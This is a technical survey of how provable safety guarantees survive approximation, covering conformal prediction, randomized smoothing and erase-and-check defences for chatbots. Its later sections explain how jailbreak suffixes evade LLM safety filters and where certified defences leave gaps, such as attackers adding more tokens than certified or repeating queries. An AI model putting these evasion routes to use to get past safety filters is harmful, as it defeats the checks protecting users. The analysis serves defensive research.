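# How much assurance survives when provable safety methods are approximated in practice

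## What a safety guarantee says and where approximation enters

Some machine-learning methods come with a mathematical proof about how often, or under what conditions, they fail. A proof might establish that no small alteration of a photograph can change a classifier's answer, or that a robot learning by trial leaves its safe region with a probability of at most 5%. Such proofs exist in certified robustness (classifiers that withstand tampering), safe exploration (learning by trial without doing harm), conformal prediction (error margins with a proved hit rate) and bandit algorithms (repeated choice with limited loss). Engineers seldom run the algorithm exactly as the proof describes. Some step takes too long or needs a quantity that nobody knows, so they approximate that step. How much of the proof still applies depends on which step they changed and on what anyone can prove about the change.

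A guarantee here is a proof that failures stay within a stated limit if the listed premises hold and a specified algorithm runs exactly.

### Premises, algorithm and conclusion

A weather service can use the simplest form of conformal prediction to put an error margin on tomorrow's temperature forecast. It sorts the errors of 99 past forecasts by size, picks the 90th smallest, say 2.1 degrees, and publishes the new forecast plus or minus 2.1 degrees. The proof assumes that reordering the 100 errors, tomorrow's included, would not change their joint distribution. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% probability of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error.

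The premise is the assumption about shuffling, which statisticians call exchangeability. A premise is a condition about the world, the data or the model that the proof assumes without showing that it holds. The algorithm is the sorting and picking. The conclusion is about coverage, the share of cases in which the published range contains the true answer.

The guarantee no longer applies if the premise, the method or the conclusion changes. If the old errors come from summer and tomorrow opens the storm season, exchangeability fails and the guarantee doesn't cover tomorrow, however carefully the service sorted the errors. If a forecaster uses twice the average error instead of sorting, the ranking argument doesn't apply even if exchangeability holds. A reader who takes the 90% to hold for stormy days in particular is relying on a different claim that nobody has proved.

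Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, cut the matter up in a similar way for AI systems at large. They ask for a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces the certificate, an output that asserts the guarantee for one particular input, model or run. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10. Ad-hoc testing sits at 1. Only at 9 does a sound bound appear, one that the true probability of failure never exceeds. (Soundness of a verifier, more generally, means that everything it passes as safe is in fact safe.)

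### Four kinds of conclusion

Conclusions differ in strength, but also in what they are about. In the list below, δ stands for the allowed failure probability.

- Certain for every input in a set: no change of up to 1% in the brightness of any pixels alters the classifier's answer for this photograph.
- True with probability at least 1−δ: a randomised test wrongly passes a vulnerable photograph at most once in 1,000 runs (δ = 0.001).
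- True on average over a population: across all days, the forecast range contains the temperature 90% of the time (δ = 0.1).
- A bound on accumulated loss, or regret: over 10,000 visitors, a news site that learns which headline to show loses at most 100 clicks compared with always showing the best one.

*SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), distinguishes deterministic verification, which never passes a vulnerable input, from probabilistic verification, which may pass one with a small fixed probability. That probability comes from the algorithm's own random draws and is independent of the input, so the limit applies even to an image that an attacker chose.

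A guarantee of average coverage allows much lower coverage on some inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows, without any assumption about the data, that if average coverage is at least 1−δ, then for any share s, at least 1−s of the inputs have coverage of at least 1−δ/s. With δ = 0.1, at least half of all days have coverage of 80% or more, and at least four-fifths have 50% or more. For nine-tenths of days the bound is zero, which is uninformative. The 90% forecast's range could therefore miss every time on a class of days that makes up a tenth of the year. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) makes the same point about robots, where a very precise prediction for one robot does not help another that receives a wrong one.

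The same gap exists in robotics when engineers limit the expected harm from accidents per run. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, warns that meeting such a limit does not make each run safe, since an average of 0.01 collisions per run still allows a collision in one of every hundred runs. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) places such limits at the lowest of its three safety levels, below constraints that hold with a set probability and constraints that always hold.

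A bound on regret limits a learner's total loss but allows a terrible choice at any particular moment. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) defines regret as the difference between the reward a learner collected and what it could have had by always choosing the single best option in hindsight. Some loss is unavoidable because the learner has to try the options to find out which is best. For example, a news site has to test its headlines on visitors, a stock example that *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) also uses. A good bound shows that the loss grows more slowly than time. If regret grows like the square root of the number of visitors, the site loses about 100 clicks over 10,000 visitors and about 1,000 over a million, so the loss per visitor falls from 1% to 0.1%.

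### Substitutions and false premises

A substitution replaces an exact step in the proved algorithm with a heuristic or one that needs less computation. Substitutions are often hard to avoid. For example, deciding exactly whether any small change to an input fools a neural network is NP-complete, as Li and colleagues note, so no fast general method is known. Four substitutions recur in the cases that follow.

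One approximation is to search part of a set instead of all of it. The permutation test shows how much a guarantee can depend on the details of doing this. The test checks whether a pattern in data could be chance by computing a score for every possible ordering of the data and counting how many orderings score at least as high as the real one. Ten data points have 3,628,800 orderings, so statisticians draw a random sample of M orderings instead. As Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) recount in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the test remains exactly valid if the statistician adds one to the count and divides by M+1. Through the late 20th century, statisticians commonly left out the "+1" and treated the sampled figure as an estimate, until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that this can push the error rate far above the promised level. With 19 sampled orderings and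 no real pattern, the real ordering scores highest about one time in 20. The uncorrected formula then gives a p-value of zero, so a researcher who meant to accept one false alarm in 1,000 gets about one in 20.

Approximation also enters when an algorithm has to invert a matrix. Many learning algorithms compute their uncertainty about an action x as xᵀV⁻¹x, where the matrix V accumulates the data so far. For a model with a million parameters, V has a trillion entries, so a common shortcut keeps only the diagonal, which is easy to invert. Suppose V is a two-by-two matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. The exact uncertainty is 10 for a length-one action along (1, −1) and about 0.53 for one along (1, 1), but the diagonal shortcut gives 1 for both.

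A third approximation replaces a valid measure of uncertainty with a rule of thumb. A proof may require uncertainty ranges whose width comes from a formula, but the formula may contain a constant that nobody can measure, or produce ranges too wide to be useful. Practitioners then use two standard deviations or some other number that has worked before.

The last and least visible source of approximation is rounding in computer arithmetic. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. A proof about real numbers that depends on whether some margin is positive can go wrong in the same way.

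A false premise voids a proof as completely as an approximation does, and the symptom can be the same. For example, ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time may contain it only 80% of the time. But the repair is different. Engineers introduced the approximation themselves, so they can find it by comparing the code with the proof. They can then run the exact step, add a correction like the "+1", or prove a limit on the error the shortcut adds. None of this helps the forecaster whose old errors come from the wrong season, who needs new data, a narrower claim, or a theorem with a weaker premise. Similarly, *Physical AI* notes that an exactly verified logical rule for a robot can rest on terms that its perception misapplies. Even a correct proof that the robot never enters a room with a person in it doesn't help when the camera misses the person.

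Using the system can also make a premise false later. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million test miles safely. That record stops being informative if human drivers start driving more aggressively around such cars. They also suggest a simple way to discount a proof for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, we can have a confidence of at least (1−ε)ⁿ in a property proved over n steps. When ε is 0.1% and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%.

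### What can remain after a substitution

Suppose a factory ships crates of 10,000 valves, each of which must hold a pressure of 10 bar. The exact procedure tests every valve at 10 bar on an accurate gauge, so its conclusion is certain for the whole crate. Exhaustive tests are often too slow or expensive, and sometimes they destroy the goods. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives the example of wartime bullets. If the army had tested every bullet, it would have had none left to ship. The factory therefore replaces the exact procedure with an approximate one.

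A guarantee may survive approximation if the error has a known bound and the safety test allows for it. Suppose a factory must check that every valve holds 10 bar, but its cheap gauge errs by up to 0.2 bar. If it tests at 10.2 bar, every valve that passes will still hold 10, though the factory will scrap some good valves. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to robots that learn by trial and reward. Earlier proofs for their training method needed estimates that are right on average, but PPO, a widely used training algorithm, produces biased ones. They proved that if training starts from a safe policy, violations of the safety limit during training stay, with high probability, within a margin made up of the bias and a sampling error that vanishes as the number of trial runs grows. An engineer who wants to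 meet the original limit can train with one that is stricter by that margin.

Approximation sometimes weakens only one of two guarantees. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) concerns a scheduler that must keep data from several sources within an age limit. At each step, its algorithm must find the safe schedule nearest to a proposed one. With an approximate search, the data still stays within the limit as long as the schedule the search returns is safe. Only the regret bound weakens, and it keeps its square-root growth if the search error shrinks fast enough.

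Including an approximation error in a guarantee is of limited use until somebody can quantify that error. The theorem in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) explicitly adds the errors of two approximate steps to the certificate. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not establish that any particular training algorithm keeps those errors small.

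A weaker guarantee may still be provable. The factory draws 300 valves at random from the crate of 10,000, tests them accurately and finds no fault. A crate with 1% faulty valves would pass this test less than 5% of the time, so the factory can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 are faulty. This is the proved floor, the strongest statement still provable after the substitution. It applies to the crate as a whole and no longer to any single valve.

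In other cases the guarantee holds only for an idealised object. The factory tests the same 300 valves, finds no fault, and reports a fault rate of zero. A theorem does stand behind the method, since the sample's rate approaches the crate's as the sample grows. But "zero" is exact only for an imaginary crate of which the 300 valves are a perfect miniature. Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, a paper in the philosophy of science, offers the vocabulary: an approximation is an inexact description of the system in hand, whereas an idealization is a different system, whose properties describe the real one inexactly. The proof is about the different system. (No extra valve separates this report from the weaker guarantee, only a calculation.)

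Finally, there may be no useful proof, leaving only measurement. Suppose an experienced inspector believes that faults cluster in one corner of the crate, tests 300 valves there and finds none. The inspector may well catch bad crates more reliably than a random sample would, but the proof covers only those 300 valves, and no theorem connects the hunch to the other 9,700. The factory has to check the hunch by re-validation, which means testing the procedure as deployed, for instance with random samples from crates that the inspector passed. This takes many trials when failures are rare. By the formula in *Physical AI*, 20 independent trials without a failure give an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and 50 trials give 5.8%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials.

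One project can fall into more than one of these categories. Mestres and colleagues also ran their method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that the implementation did not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem states what assurance is lost under its own assumptions, but the case for safety on those two machines rests on how they behaved.

### Why a void proof does not show that a system is unsafe

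The method used to check a system does not change how often it fails. A guarantee has the form "if the premises hold and the algorithm runs exactly, failures stay within the limit". When either condition is not met, the theorem does not establish whether failures stay within the limit or exceed it. Li and colleagues make the same point about verifiers that use a simplified calculation. A result of "not verified" may mean that the network is vulnerable at that input, or that the method is too loose to certify a robust network.

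Whether an approximation preserves safety depends on the direction of its error. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes learned safety checks as inner or outer bounds on the true set of safe states. An inner bound preserves safety but blocks some harmless actions, while an outer bound lets violations through. A single approximation can err in both directions. The diagonal inverse above overstates the uncertainty along (1, 1), which makes an algorithm overly conservative there, and understates it tenfold along (1, −1), where the algorithm may take an action that the exact calculation would have ruled out as too risky.

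## Randomized smoothing: exact probabilities replaced by random samples

Randomized smoothing certifies image classifiers that are too large to analyse layer by layer. The user adds random noise to every pixel of a photograph, runs the classifier on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and takes the most frequent answer. Researchers call this whole procedure the smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can alter a photograph before the smoothed classifier's answer can change. Their theorem assumes nothing about the underlying network, so others have since applied the method to malware detectors and chatbots. But the theorem needs a bound on the most likely answer's probability under noise. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a large neural network, so users estimate it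 from a random sample of noisy copies.

### The certified radius

The noise is Gaussian, with the same width σ (its standard deviation) in every pixel. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the majority answer to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no alteration shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: it is 0 at 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and 2.33 at 0.99. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A length of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 3% each.

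An alteration shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a fixed amount. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes must stay the same. To find out how many votes can change, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst network consistent with p. That network splits the space of images along a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For this network, a shift of length r lowers the majority's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a shift of length 1 leaves the majority answer with 63% of the votes, and its share falls to 50% at length 1.16. No network with the same p can lose more votes, so the radius holds for all of them. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

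### The price of sampling

Using the winner's share of the votes from 100 noisy copies as p can overstate the certified radius. If all 100 agree, the share is 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius, which would mean that no alteration can change the answer. A network with a true probability of 0.99, which supports a radius of 2.33σ, produces 100 matching votes 37% of the time. Even when the votes are split, the share exceeds the true probability about half the time.

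Sampling error can be handled with a lower confidence bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of n votes agree, the bound is the value of p, the probability that a single vote agrees, at which the chance of k or more agreeing votes is δ. Whatever the true probability is, the bound exceeds it in at most a fraction δ of runs. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which protects the digital fingerprints that websites use to match images, computes the same bound as the δ-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n−k+1.

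If all n votes agree, the calculation takes one line. The chance of n agreeing votes is pⁿ, and setting this equal to δ gives p = δ^(1/n). For δ = 0.001:

| Samples (n) | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

(The same calculation, at 95% confidence, gives the 3,000 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000.) These radii are upper limits, reached only when every vote agrees. One dissenting vote in 100 lowers the radius from 1.50σ to 1.35σ. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 agreeing votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million, even for a network that gives the same answer to every possible image and so has an infinite true radius.

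The guarantee proved after this substitution is close to the original theorem. For this particular photograph, it still covers every alteration within the radius, but the radius is smaller and the certificate may be false with probability δ.

The lower bound is valid only if the user chooses the class before counting. If a class won a vote partly by luck, its count in that vote overstates its probability. Cohen and colleagues therefore used 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class and 100,000 new ones to bound its probability. This took 110 seconds per photograph on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

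Some of the lost radius is avoidable. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that vote counts are whole numbers, so the Clopper–Pearson bound usually errs less often than the permitted rate δ. With 100 samples and a true probability above 0.933, it never errs. A version that uses one extra random number errs at a rate of exactly δ and gives somewhat larger radii.

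### What one certificate covers

The allowance δ applies to each certificate separately. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at δ = 0.001. The guarantee permits an average of 10 false certificates, and nobody can tell which ones are false. An attacker can exploit this by resubmitting a vulnerable image until the random noise produces a false certificate. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed is 63%.

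A user who wants 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are true can split the 0.1% allowed failure probability equally among them, running each at δ = 10⁻⁷. With 100,000 samples, the all-agree radius shrinks only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, but with 100 samples it falls from 1.50σ to 1.04σ.

The same division is necessary when a single certificate relies on several bounds. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) needs three bounds for each of M output regions and gives each bound an allowance of δ/(3M). Dividing by the number of classes is safe but can be very conservative with 1,000 classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) groups ImageNet's classes so that the correction typically has to cover only three to five.

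*Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, notes that the method certifies the smoothed classifier, so a certificate also doesn't cover the original network. A company that certifies by vote and then runs the network once per image has no guarantee. Voting at deployment takes much less time than certifying. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for 100 noisy copies, but with so few votes the procedure returned no answer for 12% of ImageNet photographs. An attacker can also cause this by altering an image, within the certified radius, until the votes split almost evenly.

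A constant answer can also be wrong. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of ImageNet photographs, and both correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49%.

The choice of distance matters. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 photograph by 1% is invisible to most people, but the change has a length of about 3.9, beyond the radius of 3 at which Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for only 12% of photographs. The theorem also assumes real-number arithmetic, and *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that rounding errors can invalidate certified radii.

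### Stopping early

A fixed sample of 100,000 is wasteful when the first few votes already show that an image won't be certified. Choosing a smaller number in advance keeps the guarantee valid, provided that the bound uses that number. Watching the votes arrive and stopping as soon as the bound looks good does not, because each check is another chance for the bound to be wrong. Suppose the true probability is exactly the value needed for the radius. A user who recomputes the ordinary bound after every vote, indefinitely, will eventually, with probability one, get a bound that is too high. For the same reason, as Voráček explains, someone who has drawn 100,000 samples and just missed the target cannot draw more and test again, since the first test has already used all of δ.

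One correction is to decide in advance when to check the bound and divide δ among the checks. Horváth and colleagues did this in 2022 with four sample sizes between 100 and 120,000, allotting δ/4 to each. Voráček's confidence sequences let the user stop at any time. One of them updates the bound only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, and allots δ/(k(k+1)) to the update at 2ᵏ samples, so the total never exceeds δ however long sampling continues.

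The other method uses an imaginary bet. For each candidate value of p, a gambler bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. In a fair game, the gambler's chance of ever multiplying their money by 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, so the user can discard any value for which this happens. To decide whether CIFAR-10 images were robust at radius 0.5, the betting method needed 531 samples on average, compared with 1,976 for the four-look scheme. At radius 2, it needed 2,130, compared with 4,623. Both methods keep the guarantee for each single image, so this is the one large saving that does not weaken the assurance.

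The betting argument also works outside image classification. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses it to certify several safety margins at once while a machine runs, though the proof shows only that the risk at a certified margin was acceptable at some earlier moment. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) certifies whole trajectories of a controlled system and requires the user to fix the stopping rule before sampling. The event being tested must be fixed independently of the samples, or the bound must cover all the candidate events simultaneously.

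Searching over noise levels is a less obvious way of peeking. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) smoothed a malware detector with 50 votes per file, then searched for the largest σ at which the lower bound still exceeded one half. They report no correction for the repeated tests. A more basic problem is that they added Gaussian noise to only a tenth of the features they kept in each copy. The proof of R = σΦ⁻¹(p) requires noise on all of them, so no theorem supports their radius. The measurements are still encouraging. With noise on 40% of the feature groups, the smoothed detector caught 99.6% of malware, compared with 87% for the unprotected one.

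### Moving the samples out of deployment

Two methods from 2026 do the computationally heavy sampling once, during preparation, and then certify each new image with very little computation, but neither keeps the guarantee for an individual image.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. It then subtracts a safety margin set by conformal calibration on images held out from training. One run of this network replaces 10,000 runs on noisy copies of the image. Across four image collections, the share of correct, certified answers stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the share from ordinary sampling.

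The proof is much weaker than these results suggest. It bounds the failure rate only on average over images exchangeable with the calibration set, and the main experiments allow a failure rate of 25%, though Park and colleagues also tested stricter levels, down to 1%. At the 25% level, the method certified correct answers for 27% of images on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest collection, so the theorem alone does not rule out that most of those certificates are false. The sampling baseline also ran at δ = 0.25, but its limit holds for each image. The guarantee also doesn't cover an image that somebody has already tampered with, because that image is not exchangeable with clean ones. An ordinary smoothing certificate does cover it, since it holds for whatever image the user submits.

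Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, address that gap with a proxy that approves an image if the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred clean images and measure how often the proxy approves an image that fails the full certificate. They then use the smoothing formula to allow for tampering. To keep false approvals below 5% under any alteration of length 0.14, with σ = 0.5, they must calibrate to 2.7% on clean images. The guarantee is an average over inputs, meaning that at most 5% of all inputs are approved even though an attacker has changed the answer.

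On ImageNet, the proxy approved 56% of photographs at this radius, compared with 70% for full sampling. Approval takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, which reduces the total from 2,000 runs to 51, including the 50 used to vote on the label. The proxy approved 2.29% of photographs that the full certificate refused, which is an upper limit on its false approvals. However, the 5% allowance is a share of all inputs, so the guarantee permits about 9% of the approved photographs to be false approvals.

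The correction for tampering quickly becomes severe as the radius grows. At radius 0.5 the clean-image limit is 0.4%, and the proxy approves 29% of photographs, compared with 55%. At radius 0.75 the limit is 0.08%. No threshold can meet that with 500 calibration images, because the formula adds one imaginary failure, which makes the estimated rate at least 1/501, or about 0.2%. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that tolerate a bounded error rate, such as auditing large datasets or choosing which inputs to run the full certificate on.

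### Smoothing for language models

The original theorem applies with little change to chatbots that also accept images. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept a harmful text request fixed, added noise to the accompanying image and had a second model classify each reply as harmful or harmless. Smoothing can certify this classification because it has only two possible outcomes.

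They also measured how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples. With 100 samples, it was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 samples and about 50% of the radius from 10,000, close to the 61% and 47% in the table above. Certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000. Their procedure uses the same samples to pick the winning verdict and to bound its probability, which with two verdicts can at most double the error rate, so halving δ corrects for it.

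A guarantee about the judge's verdict extends to the reply itself only under a further assumption. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid if the judge errs less than half the time, but their proof assumes that it mislabels harmful and harmless replies equally often. Suppose 80% of replies are harmless, and the judge misses a tenth of the harmful ones but never flags a harmless one. It will then call 82% of replies harmless, and the bound can be too high.

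Text has no natural counterpart to Gaussian noise, so researchers replace or delete words and characters at random. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies detectors of harmful requests this way. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens (words or word fragments). Like the original bounds, this one holds for any replacement of that many tokens, but it is small. *CluCERT* (2025) computes its radius on a filtered version of the prompt, so the radius measures changes to the filtered text, not to what the user typed.

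SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into harmful answers, by changing random characters in several copies of a prompt and taking the majority outcome. Its certificate relies on a much stronger premise, set out in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that the attacker's added text stops working entirely once k or more of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that attack success declines gradually and doesn't reach zero.

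They replaced the premise with a weaker one, that the attack still works with probability at most ε after k changes, and fitted a curve to measured attacks to choose ε and k. For one attack on Llama 2, changing six characters brought the success rate below 5%, and they conclude that 10 copies then suffice for a 95% defence rate. The algebra is correct if the premise holds, but the premise concerns each attack text, whereas the curve describes average success over a set of known attacks. An attacker needs only one text that works reliably, and a set with an average of 5% could include a few that work almost every time.

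## Erase-and-check: a full enumeration replaced by a partial search

Erase-and-check screens prompts before they reach a chatbot. Like SmoothLLM, it defends against attackers who add text to a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards, but its proof doesn't depend on how fragile the added text is. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as one of the first such defences with a proved detection rate. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the prompt in every allowed way, runs an ordinary safety filter on the original prompt and each remainder, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. There can be billions of remainders, so Kumar and colleagues also tested three shortcuts that check only some of them.

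### Why checking every deletion works

Suppose an attacker adds six tokens to the end of a 16-token harmful request. Erase-and-check runs the filter on all 22 tokens, then on the first 21, then the first 20, and so on. After six deletions, only the original request remains. If the filter flags that request, erase-and-check flags the altered prompt, whatever the six tokens were.

If erase-and-check deletes up to d tokens and its filter detects a certain fraction of unaltered harmful requests, the method detects at least the same fraction after an attacker adds up to d tokens. This also holds for a filter whose answers vary from run to run, because the filter always checks the original request at least once. The same argument covers a block of tokens inserted in the middle, or tokens scattered through the request, as long as the method tries deleting every possible block or every possible set.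 The guarantee can be calculated from the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, without running any attacks.

Erase-and-check labels a prompt harmful if even one remainder is flagged, whereas randomized smoothing needs a majority. Kumar and colleagues showed that a majority vote over the same remainders could not certify additions longer than d/2. Erase-and-check can do without a majority because it defends only against harmful requests being made to look safe. Attackers have little reason to make a safe request look harmful.

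Checking extra remainders raises the risk of false alarms, since the filter can err on each one. With deletions of up to 20 tokens from the end, the method still passed 97% or 98% of safe prompts, depending on the filter, but ChatGPT had written those prompts on subjects far from anything harmful, such as solar energy and Halloween. Some false alarms follow from the theorem itself. If the filter flags the first half of "How do forgers copy banknotes, and how can a cashier spot the fakes?" on its own, erase-and-check has to flag the whole question. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* raises the same difficulty, that a short ending can change what a request means.

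### What the 92% and 100% support

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. The first was Llama 2, a general-purpose chatbot that they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test collection. The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task on part of AdvBench. It flagged all 120 requests they held back for testing. By the theorem, these rates also hold when up to d tokens of any kind are added to the same requests.

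The 100% is exact for those 120 requests but only an estimate for new requests of the same kind. A filter that misses 2.5% of requests would still catch all 120 about 5% of the time, so the test supports a detection rate of at least about 97.5% at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to requests like those in AdvBench, which average about 16 tokens. If the filter does worse on longer or more carefully worded requests, the guarantee is weaker for those requests too.

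### How many deletions there are

The number of remainders depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. With a limit of six added tokens, the counts are:

| Position of the added tokens | 20-token prompt | 100-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 6 | 6 |
| In one block anywhere | 105 | 585 |
| Scattered anywhere | 60,459 | 1.27 billion |

On one data-centre graphics processor, DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover a single block of up to 30 tokens. For scattered tokens, it took 0.32 seconds to cover two, 4.59 seconds to cover four and 28.11 seconds to cover six, and the test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) criticises the method for requiring exponentially more computation as the number of tokens grows. This is true for scattered tokens, but each further token added at the end requires only one more run of the filter.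 The paper also points out that an attacker can escape the guarantee by adding more than d tokens.

### Three shortcuts

RandEC checks the full prompt and a random share r of the remainders. In the main test, d was 20 and r was 0.3, so it checked six of the 20 remainders.

In each round, GreedyEC tries deleting each token in turn and keeps the deletion that most raises the filter's harmfulness score. It flags the prompt as soon as the filter rates a shortened version as more likely harmful than safe.

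GradEC gives each token a weight between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept). It adjusts all the weights at once using the filter's gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes. After each adjustment it rounds the weights to 0 or 1 and runs the filter on the result.

Kumar and colleagues tested all three on endings of up to 20 tokens. They produced these endings with a single automated attack, GCG, adapted to the DistilBERT filter. Without deletions, the filter detected none of the prompts with 20 added tokens. RandEC detected over 90%, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. GreedyEC detected over 94% with nine rounds, in less than 0.06 seconds, and flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts. GradEC reached 76% after 100 rounds and took up to 0.4 seconds.

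### A floor of 30% under a measured 90%

Kumar and colleagues describe all three shortcuts as empirical defences without certified guarantees. But RandEC does keep a weaker guarantee, by a short calculation that is not in their paper. Suppose the attacker has added between one and d tokens at the end. Exactly one remainder is then the original request, and RandEC includes it in its sample with probability r. If it does, the filter flags it with the same probability as it would flag the plain request. The sample doesn't depend on the attacker's choice of tokens or on the filter's verdict, so the two probabilities multiply, and on average over harmful requests

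detection rate ≥ r·a.

With r = 0.3, the proved floor is 30% using DistilBERT's 100%, 29% using the more cautious 97.5%, and 28% using Llama 2's 92%. The floor holds for every ending of up to 20 tokens, even if the attacker knows how RandEC works, provided that the attacker can't predict the sample and the sample contains no repeats. If repeats are allowed, six draws include the original request only 26% of the time.

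Nobody can prove a higher floor from r and a alone, because RandEC's detection rate is exactly r if the filter flags the original request but no other version of the prompt. The measured rate was three times as high, so the filter must have flagged other remainders too. If it flags three of the 20, a sample of six includes at least one of them 68% of the time. If it flags six, that rises to 92%. The measured rate of just over 90% is therefore what we would expect if the filter flagged about six remainders of each prompt.

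Nothing in the test discouraged this, because Kumar and colleagues ran the attack against the plain filter. The attack succeeded as soon as the full prompt passed, even if the remainders would not. An attacker who targeted RandEC would want the remainders to pass too. They did not test how close such an attacker could get to the 30% floor.

Random sampling reduces assurance far more in erase-and-check than in randomized smoothing. In smoothing, the sample estimates a share of votes, and 1,000 votes estimate it well however many noisy copies are possible. Erase-and-check has to find one particular remainder, and the chance that a random sample includes it equals the share of remainders checked. A floor of 90% would take 18 of the 20 checks, only two fewer than full enumeration. For a fixed number of random checks, the floor is lowest when full enumeration would take the most checks. With six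 tokens scattered through a 20-token prompt, 1,000 random checks out of 60,459 give a floor of 1.7%.

Random deletion can support a stronger guarantee if the method counts votes instead. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly hide randomly chosen tokens in the prompt and take the majority verdict. They put a Clopper–Pearson bound on the majority's share, so the certificate allows for sampling error. However, their condition for certifying a given number of token changes is too lenient. When half of the random samples contain none of the attacker's tokens, any majority satisfies it. The attacker may control every vote in the other half, so a verdict with 60% of the votes could fall to 10%. A valid condition would require the majority's lead to exceed twice the share of samples that the attacker can affect.

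GreedyEC and GradEC have no floor for altered prompts. After nine rounds, GreedyEC has deleted nine tokens, so at least 11 of 20 added tokens remain and it can't have reached the original request. Its 94% came entirely from other remainders that the filter happened to flag. More rounds would not create a floor, because the filter's scores determine which token is deleted next, and the attacker's tokens influence those scores. They also influence GradEC's weights. RandEC becomes the full method as r approaches 1. An operator who wants GreedyEC's measured performance could run it alongside RandEC and flag a prompt if either one does, which keeps the 30% floor.

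### Repeated attempts

Full erase-and-check with DistilBERT gives the same answer every time. If the filter catches a request in its plain form, no addition within the limit will ever get that request through, however often the attacker tries. (Llama 2's answers vary, so repetition can help an attacker there.)

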